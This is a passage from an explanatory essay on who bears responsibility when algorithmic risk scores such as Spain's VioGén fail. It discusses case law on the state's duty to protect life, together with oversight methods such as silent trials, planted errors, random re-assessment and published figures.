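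| M-25-21 | A timely human review, where the agency considers it appropriate |
| UK rules | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, if the approval wasn't "meaningful" |
| Brazil's Article 20 | Probably nothing, unless she can show that the approval was a formality |

### One death and four contributors

These laws help only people who are alive to use them. After a death, someone has to work out who was responsible, which is hard when the system has several steps.

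In an invented case, Ana tells the police that her former partner is threatening her. The risk tool, which the ministry bought from a vendor, gives her 18 points. Women with 22 or more count as medium risk and get regular patrols. An officer signs off on "low", and three weeks later the man kills Ana. An inquiry then establishes four things:

- The vendor knew that a question about stalking should have added two more points, but had left the correction for the next version.
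- The ministry had raised the threshold from 20 to 22 because it was short of patrol officers.
- The supervisor had allowed 15 minutes for each case.
- The officer therefore hadn't phoned a neighbour, who knew that the man had bought a shotgun. That would have added three points.

| What had gone differently | Ana's score | Threshold | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 22 | Low |
| The vendor corrected the weight | 20 | 22 | Low |
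| The ministry kept the old threshold | 18 | 20 | Low |
| The officer recorded the shotgun | 21 | 22 | Low |
| Vendor and ministry | 20 | 20 | Medium |
| Vendor and officer | 23 | 22 | Medium |
| Ministry and officer | 21 | 20 | Medium |

Any two of these changes would have raised Ana's score to medium risk, but no single change would have. The vendor, the ministry and the officer can therefore each truthfully say that correcting only their own part would not have been enough, and the supervisor can say that he never saw her file.

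So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's mistake, but here it seems to clear everybody, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask what each of them knew and could reasonably have done. This counts against the vendor, because it knew about the fault.

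A court can also treat the state as a single defendant instead of dividing up the blame. A Uruguayan court did this after Daiana Laguna's former partner killed her in the street. She had reported him five times in 58 days and asked for him to wear an electronic tag, and a hospital had described her situation as high risk. No algorithm was involved. The case against the state covered 22 errors by the police, a court and prosecutors, according to *Condena histórica al Estado por femicidio de Daiana Laguna* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

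A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create such a gap, because they may behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could have predicted or controlled. Ana's case has no such gap, because the vendor knew of the fault and the ministry chose the threshold deliberately. A gap is also unlikely with VioGén, because it uses a fixed sum of weights.

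A gap in responsibility could arise if the vendor had tested a learning model properly, the officer had recorded the shotgun, and the model had still put Ana in the lowest group because of an interaction between two inputs that nobody could have anticipated. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame for the score. But whoever chose to rely on a model with unpredictable failures, where a mistake could kill, would still have to justify that choice. A government can also compensate Ana's children even if nobody was at fault.

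The third concept is the "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

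Ana's officer is in this position. She could have raised Ana's level by hand, whatever the score, so an override is the one act that would certainly have changed the result. On paper this makes her the obvious person to blame, although she had 15 minutes and didn't know about the shotgun. Green warned that agencies could shift blame to their reviewers in this way, and the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo described the same pattern in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). She said people credit the system when it succeeds but call its failures human error.

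The concept doesn't excuse every operator, though. If Ana had mentioned the shotgun and the officer hadn't bothered to record it, blaming the officer would be fair.

Vendors have usually been hard to hold liable, but new EU rules on defective products may change this. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the rules treat software as a product and let victims' families claim without proving negligence. Families would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, and Ana's table shows how a vendor would dispute causation. A tool that a ministry builds for its own police probably doesn't count as a product on the market, so the rules wouldn't cover it.

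### The duty to protect life

European human rights law gives families another route, against the state. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, the authorities must sometimes protect one private person from another. The European Court of Human Rights set out the test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The state breaches its duty if

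1. the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, and
2. they failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk.

The court added that the duty mustn't place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The Osman family lost because the judges weren't persuaded that the police should have recognised a threat to life at any decisive stage.

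The test sets no percentage, but a British case suggests how small a "real" risk can be. In *Rabone* (2012) the UK Supreme Court considered a hospital that had let a suicidal patient go home for the weekend. An expert put her risk of suicide at about 5 percent on the first day, rising to 20 percent by the third, and the court held that this risk was real and immediate. In the earlier hypothetical police example, each flagged person had a 0.24 percent risk of being killed within a year. Such a flag would hardly be enough on its own, and a duty to guard all 10,021 flagged people would be the kind of burden the court ruled out.

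The duty also covers emergency calls. In 2009 Joanna Michael phoned the police in Wales and said her former partner was threatening to kill her. The call reached a neighbouring force, which passed it on without mentioning the threat to her life. South Wales Police then graded it for a response within an hour instead of an immediate one, and he killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that her family couldn't sue for negligence but could pursue a claim under Article 2. American families have less protection. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected a mother's constitutional claim against a town whose police hadn't enforced a restraining order before her husband killed their three daughters.

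The European court has adapted the Osman test to domestic violence. According to García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, it held in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009) that a family need only show that reasonable measures could have changed the outcome or reduced the harm, not that protection would have saved the victim. One judge later argued that the word "immediate" in the test should become "present", since police who wait until an attack is imminent will usually arrive too late. In *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), the court said authorities must take account of how domestic violence tends to recur.

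*Kurt v. Austria* (2021) then set out how authorities should assess the risk. A woman had reported her husband's violence, and the police barred him from the family home. The order didn't cover the children's school, where he shot their eight-year-old son three days later. The court held that authorities must respond immediately to such reports and carry out an autonomous, proactive and comprehensive risk assessment. "Autonomous" here means that the police can't rely only on the victim's own view of her danger. They must also collect information themselves and consider the risk to each child separately.

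The judges said that standardised checklists based on sound research can help make an assessment comprehensive. This supports using tools like VioGén as part of an investigation, since its form covers several of the factors the court had listed in *Opuz*, such as weapons, threats and earlier violence. But an assessment is hardly proactive if it relies on an exhausted woman's answers and nobody checks them against other sources.

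### Does a low score excuse the state?

The words "ought to have known" mean that a low score by itself is a weak excuse. If the score is low because the police never asked about a gun, the state is responsible for not asking. If the police recorded alarming facts and the software still produced a low score, the police knew those facts. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that Spanish officers can't then blame the algorithm, because they could have raised the risk level or told the court what they had found.

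A low score also doesn't justify ignoring later events. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in January 2022, got a restraining order a few days after her report. Her family and friends told The New York Times that her husband largely ignored it, moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said that when he appealed to her lawyer, he was told the police wouldn't act because the score was low. If that is what happened, officials relied on the old score when her husband's later conduct should have led them to reassess the risk.

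But a low score can help the state's defence if the police investigated properly and found nothing to suggest a danger to life. In the *Kurt* case, for example, the judges found by ten votes to seven that Austria had not breached its duty, because the police couldn't have recognised a lethal threat to the children from what they knew at the time. Austria won because of the facts its police had gathered, and a score without such facts would be a much weaker defence.

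### The claim over Stefany González Escarraman

Spain's National Court applied similar reasoning to a VioGén score in September 2020. Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her in 2016, a month after the software rated her risk as negligible and a judge refused her a restraining order. Her parents and children claimed compensation from the state. Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, analyses the judgment in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021). His article calls the victim Raquel, but the dates, place and injuries match those in Escarraman's case.

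Spain's constitution entitles people to compensation for harm caused by public services, with exceptions such as force majeure. The family argued that the Civil Guard's rating of her risk as negligible had led the judge to refuse the order and was the decisive factor in her death. The Council of State, which advises the government, recommended rejecting the claim. The majority thought the rating couldn't have caused the killing and said the family could consider a separate claim for judicial error. The family therefore had to choose the right procedure, because claims over the police rating and the judge's decision followed different ones.

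A dissenting opinion in the Council of State listed evidence the Civil Guard could have used. A medical report recorded injuries to Escarraman's face and neck, while her husband, who said she had attacked him, had none. Relatives had witnessed the assault. She had previously reported him for threatening her with a knife, though she withdrew that complaint. She also said that he had forced her to have sex and had once wanted to kill his first wife with his service weapon, when he was a policeman in the Dominican Republic. Spain could have requested his criminal record from that country under a 1981 treaty.

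More warnings came after the first assessment. Five days after she asked for protection, her husband walked into a municipal office where staff were interviewing her. She turned pale, shook and could hardly speak. The office was in touch with the Civil Guard six days before her death, but nobody raised her risk level.

The court largely agreed with the dissent and found the state liable because the officers had enough evidence to give Escarraman more protection than the lowest level provided. It accepted that they had formally followed the protocol and that nobody could know whether a higher rating would have saved her. The claim didn't cover the judge's refusal of a restraining order. The court said that decision was the judge's alone and the police rating didn't bind her, but the rating gave her specialised information and also determined what the police would do.

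This was the right result, but the dissent that the court praised is wrong to treat the murder as conclusive proof that the rating was mistaken, because some women who are accurately rated as low risk will still be killed. The evidence about the injuries and the later incident is strong enough to support the result without this argument.

The court also couldn't tell whether the formula had failed. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out that no outside expert could check it, so nobody can be sure that only the officers were at fault. The dissent even found no trace of the completed forms in the file. The judges attributed the failure to the people whose conduct they could examine. This fits Elish's concept, although the ministry, not the individual officers, had to compensate the family.

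According to García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, this was the first time a Spanish court had found such failures without prompting from abroad. Ángela González Carreño's former husband killed their daughter during a court-approved visit in 2003. She did not win in the Supreme Court until 2018, four years after a United Nations committee found that Spain had violated her rights.

Itziar Prats is a psychologist from Castellón whose husband killed their two daughters in 2018. In 2021, without waiting for a judgment, the government acknowledged a chain of errors by the interior and justice ministries and agreed to pay compensation. The Council of State found fault with the algorithm, the officers and the legal professionals, and stressed that the police had used an outdated version of VioGén when a newer one existed. This failure is very similar to the vendor's in Ana's case, and it came to light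 because the inquiry examined the tool as well as the officers.

### Does a high score bind it?

A high score makes it much harder for the authorities to deny that they knew of a danger. In Spain, officers must also carry out the police measures attached to each risk level. If they never make the patrols that a woman's level requires and she is killed, her family has a strong case without having to challenge the formula.

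The Osman duty requires only reasonable measures, and some victims die even though officials have taken several. Tulia, the woman from Córdoba whom VioGén had rated at medium risk, had a restraining order that required her former husband to stay 500 metres away. According to El Español, she declined a police escort home and to court, and neither the prosecutor nor her own lawyer asked the judge to detain him. A court would have to decide whether the police should have done more anyway, such as watching him on the morning of the hearing, and it couldn't decide that from the medium rating alone.

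A pending Spanish claim may show how far a high risk rating obliges the state to act, because nobody can argue in that case that the score understated the danger. In September 2026 the family of a woman killed in Madrid by her former partner announced that they would seek compensation. The police had put her on maximum alert after she reported him three times, according to Público's *La familia de una mujer asesinada en Madrid por su expareja reclamará* (2026).

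Courts should be careful about making liability depend only on the risk label. If the state were automatically liable for the death of someone labelled "high risk" but protected when the label was "low risk", a ministry could reduce its liability by raising the threshold for "high risk", as Ana's did because it had too few patrol officers. A woman whose history and score of 21 points had not changed would then lose her patrols, and her family would have no claim if she were killed.

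## Controls on the system instead of the single case

When a ministry raises a threshold because it is short of patrol officers, it changes the protection of thousands of women at once. An officer reviewing one woman's file can't undo that, so somebody has to control the system itself. Green doubts that reviewers can reliably catch a model's mistakes and wants the main safeguard to be institutional oversight, meaning control of whether and how an agency uses a system.

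### Green's two stages

In the first stage, Green would require an agency to write a report before it adopts an algorithm. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has been rigorously tested for the task and outsiders can inspect its code and data. He wants stricter tests where errors can do more harm.

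| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

A cardiac arrest alert fits fairly well in the bottom left, because whether the patient is in cardiac arrest is a question of fact and the ambulance crew soon learns the answer. Liver allocation is harder to place. Green thinks that weighing predictions against other aims, as liver allocation requires, calls for discretion, but a committee can do that weighing once for everybody and write the result into a rule.

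The report must also show that staff can oversee the algorithm as planned. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople, then testing the people who would do the job. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if it improves their decisions, and it needs a plan for monitoring those decisions afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed in 2022 required such tests before adoption. The Swedish trial in which dispatchers chose better with a risk score than without one resembles what he proposes, although it took place in a working dispatch centre.

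In the second stage the agency publishes its report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public report and an open meeting. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. After a death, people would ask whether the agency should have adopted the system, as well as what the officer did.

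### Delay, capture and the person harmed today

If a model is good, people die while a review delays it. Suppose a six-month review looks at a model that has an 80 percent chance of preventing two deaths a month and a 20 percent chance of causing three. The delay leads to an expected 9.6 deaths that a good model would have prevented (0.8 × 2 × 6). If the agency would otherwise take three years to notice that a bad model was killing people, the review prevents an expected 21.6 deaths (0.2 × 3 × 36), more than the delay causes. But if the agency would notice within a year, the review prevents at most 7.2, fewer than the delay causes. The case for quick approval is therefore stronger when an agency monitors its system well. In an emergency like the one in which England adopted QCovid, a government could approve a model for three months and let the approval lapse unless the full review has finished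 by then.

Political capture is harder to answer. The agency writes the report about its own project, and most of the voters who elect councillors will never report a violent partner or need a liver. Warnings can also be ignored. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes a Dutch pilot in which an algorithm called GeoMatch helped decide where refugees would live. According to one official risk report, some of the variables clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination", but the pilot went ahead anyway. Green's approval stage would at least have given somebody the power to stop it. An elected council might still have approved the pilot, but the people affected would have known who approved it. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge.

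Controls on the system are worth having because some faults are almost impossible to see from a single case. But an earlier council vote does nothing for a patient whose score is wrong tonight, which is a good reason to keep overrides and appeals as well.

### Silent trials

A file format caused one such fault. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on old images. They then ran a silent trial, in which the model scored real patients as they arrived but the people treating them didn't see the scores. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

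The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for both differences barely helped. The main problem was that they had trained the model on JPEG files but were now giving it PNG files. Once they converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A doctor looking at one infant's result would have had little chance of finding the problem.

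Most silent trials probably reveal smaller problems. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models making predictions about laboratory tests generally scored several percentage points lower on live hospital data than on old records, possibly in part because some of the archived data weren't available at the moment of prediction. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a more recent system that read 884 clinical notes in a 2025 silent trial and also did somewhat worse than in earlier tests. The base rate can shift too. In a silent run described in *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1 percent of the chest X-rays came from patients who got worse within four days, compared with 20.3 percent in the older test data. A hospital that planned its beds around the older figure would have expected about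 twice as many emergencies as it got.

Staff don't see the scores in a silent trial, so it can't reveal automation bias or show whether they will ignore the alerts. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. There are no formal guidelines for these trials. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

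A big advantage of a silent trial for police protection is that the score can't trigger any help, so the women whom that help would have saved don't end up in the records as false alarms. But the score may also rate a woman as in extreme danger without anyone telling the police. That is defensible while nobody knows whether the score works, but becomes less so the longer it seems to work. The force should decide before the trial how much evidence would end it.

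### Phased introduction, and Amsterdam's withdrawal

After a silent trial, an agency can start with a few districts or a share of its cases, and expand only if the results meet targets it set in advance. Duke University's health system sets its targets relative to existing practice before it builds a model, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. The measures include the number of alerts per shift and the consequences of each false positive and false negative. Problems with workload and data transfer tend to appear during a limited rollout, while they affect few people. For much the same reason, prosecutors in Minas Gerais wanted Core-MG to replace the old bed system gradually.

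Amsterdam took a model called Smart Check through several stages before abandoning it. The model screened applications for welfare, not emergency help. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, to pick out applications that might contain errors. A high score led to an investigation, which could include demands for bank statements or a home visit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and investigate fewer people. A council of welfare recipients and advocates got the city to drop some variables, including age, but the city went ahead with the experiment even though the council still wanted it stopped.

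Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results, which the newsroom checked with the city's help.

| Stage | What the city did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test without consequences | Had experts re-examine applications that the model had flagged | The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one |
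| Correction | Changed the weight of past cases in the training data | Most of that gap disappeared |
| Live pilot, June to August 2023 | Let the model screen every new application | The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others |

The pilot also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had started. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the whole project ended in autumn 2024, partly because of political pressure, after costing hundreds of thousands of euros.

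That money was reasonably well spent, since three months of live use revealed faults that the earlier test had missed. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It suspended the model after journalists had tested it for this.

Amsterdam's design had two weaknesses that an emergency service shouldn't copy. First, the model did all the screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare it with caseworkers working at the same time. The city had earlier found that its caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and leaving them a random third of the applications would have shown whether the model was any worse. Second, the test without consequences covered only the applications that the model had flagged. That made sense for a city worried about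 harassing innocent people, but in triage the worst errors are usually among the people the model didn't flag.

### Planted errors

Once a system is in use, planted errors can show whether staff are still checking. The best evidence comes from airport scanners, which add fictional threats to the images of some bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The scanners added a threat to 2.9 percent of bag images.

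The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in the 1,184 tests that the researchers analysed. Screeners who were better at spotting planted images were also better at catching real items, so planted images are a useful measure of performance. However, screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so their scores on planted images overstate how often they catch real ones.

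About 100 planted images per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly, with a reliability of 0.7. This means that 70 percent of the variation in their results reflected real differences in performance and the rest was chance. If a poor result has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose as screeners found more of them, either because they had improved or because they had come to recognise the images. The researchers advise replacing the easy images once screeners find about 90 percent of those planted.

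A dispatcher who gets one planted error each working day would see 100 in about five months and 214 in about ten. The agency can learn about the whole dispatch room much sooner, because 40 dispatchers who each get five planted errors in a month provide 200 results. But planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. The Toronto researchers did not know to plant a PNG file, and they would have fixed the problem if they had.

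### Re-assessing low scores at random

To find errors nobody has thought of, an agency can re-assess a random sample of real cases. Take an invented city where software ranks emergency calls and scores 10,000 of them as low priority each month. The city picks 200 of these at random. A nurse who can't see the score listens to the recording, phones the caller and decides how urgent the call was. If 1 percent of the low scores are wrong, then

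wrong scores found each month = 200 × 0.01 = 2

| | 1 percent wrong | 2 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong low scores each month | 100 | 200 |
| Found in one month's sample | 2 | 4 |
| Found in five months' samples | 10 | 20 |

If a software update doubled the error rate, the nurse would find about four wrong scores a month instead of two. Four in one month is weak evidence of a change, because chance alone produces four or more in about one normal month in seven. The city needs about five months of results. If it investigates whenever a five-month total reaches 16, it will raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of normal five-month periods and detect a real doubling about 84 percent of the time. After five months at the doubled rate, the software will have given 1,000 wrong low scores, 500 more than without the update.

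Re-assessing 1,000 calls a month instead of 200 would give the same certainty after one month rather than five, but the monthly workload would be five times as large. If the nurse recognises only 70 percent of the wrong scores, reaching that certainty with 200 calls a month takes about seven months.

The sample also protects small groups poorly. If 5 percent of callers speak little English, the nurse will listen to about ten of their calls a month. Even if the error rate on those calls triples from 1 to 3 percent, she will find only one extra error every five months. The city would have to sample these callers more heavily to notice the increase.

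The two callers the nurse finds each month can still get an ambulance if she phones them quickly enough. The other 98 benefit from the sample only if the city uses it to correct the software before they call again.

### Investigating deaths after a low score

A sample of 200 will rarely include a death, so the city should look for deaths separately by matching its call records with death records. If five callers a month die within two days of getting a low score, investigators can review all five cases in detail and find problems that a count wouldn't reveal, such as a question missing from the dispatcher's form. The inquiry into the Castellón killings, for example, found that the police had been using an outdated version of VioGén, which acceptance rates would not have shown.

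Investigators who know that a caller died will hear warnings in almost any recording. The city could instead give investigators each dead caller's recording with four from survivors who had the same score, without saying who died, and ask them to pick the caller in most danger. If they pick the one who died only about one time in five, as they would by guessing, the recordings probably held no warning that the dispatchers could have used. If they do much better than that, the recordings contain warnings that the software or the dispatchers are missing.

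Death reviews don't cover people who survived with lasting injuries, or callers whose names the city never learned. They also don't cover high scores. An agency that investigated only deaths after low scores could easily reduce the number of those deaths by scoring more people as high risk, even to the point where its ambulances couldn't keep up.

### Publishing what happened

All of these controls produce figures that the agency would sometimes prefer to keep private. If it has to publish them, with overrides and outcomes for each risk level, outsiders can notice problems that its managers overlook or ignore. A public register that only describes systems is a much weaker check. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's register, marks the model as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and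 judges applications better than staff do. The entry, last changed in September 2025, omits the pilot's results, which contradicted both claims.

Spain's Interior Ministry has argued that an external audit of VioGén could endanger the women in its files. Amsterdam faced a similar problem because European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this took a lot of time and required some trust, and that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The same arrangement in Spain would still be much better than relying on court records, as Eticas had to do for its audit of VioGén.

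### Expiry dates and a way back

Nobody has to act on published figures. A patient group objected to the five-year cap before the UK's liver scheme began in 2018, but the cap remained after the scheme was revised in 2022. With an expiry date, permission to use a system ends automatically after, say, two years unless the agency presents new evidence and gets it renewed. The liver committee would then have had to defend the cap several times and explain why it still had no data from a longer follow-up. An expiry date doesn't help with a fault that appears the week after a renewal, and a busy council may well renew everything without reading it.

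It is also an empty threat if the agency can't work without the system. In Minas Gerais, fear of another sudden switch was part of the reason the state court's president let Core-MG keep running. A working manual fallback means staff can rank cases without the score, using a written procedure they have practised recently. The invented city could switch off the software for one shift a month, with extra dispatchers on duty. Dispatchers would then keep the kind of skills that Patriot crews lost, and the calls from those shifts would show how well they now do without a score. But a planned shift with extra staff is much easier than a power cut during a heatwave, so a good result wouldn't show that dispatchers could cope with one.

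### What the controls cost

For the invented city, the monthly work might look like this.

| Control | Work each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-assessment | 200 calls at 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Death investigations | 5 deaths at 8 hours each | 40 |
| Planted errors | 200 cases at 6 minutes each, including preparation | 20 |
| Practice without the score | 2 extra dispatchers for a 10-hour shift | 20 |
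| Published figures | Analysis and checking | 20 |
| Total | | 150 |

That is roughly one full-time employee, or 2.5 percent of the working time of 40 dispatchers. The silent trial and the public review are additional costs, but the city pays them only when it adopts or replaces a system.

If dispatch room staff do the 150 hours of checks during their normal shifts, callers will wait longer for an answer, and a short-staffed manager will be tempted to cancel the checks. The city should therefore set aside money for the checks when it buys the software. It could make the vendor pay for the silent trial as a condition of the sale, as long as the vendor doesn't choose who judges the results. If the software saves less than the checks cost and doesn't rank calls better than the dispatchers did, the city has no good reason to buy it.

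A small town has to re-assess a larger share of its calls. With 1,000 low-scored calls a month, it needs to re-assess the same 200 to notice a doubling in five months, which is one call in five instead of one in 50. Ten such towns with the same software could pool their samples and re-assess 20 calls each. They would notice a fault in the software as quickly as the city does, but not a fault that affected only one town. A national government could also pay for the re-assessments, so that a local manager who is short of staff couldn't spend the money on filling shifts.
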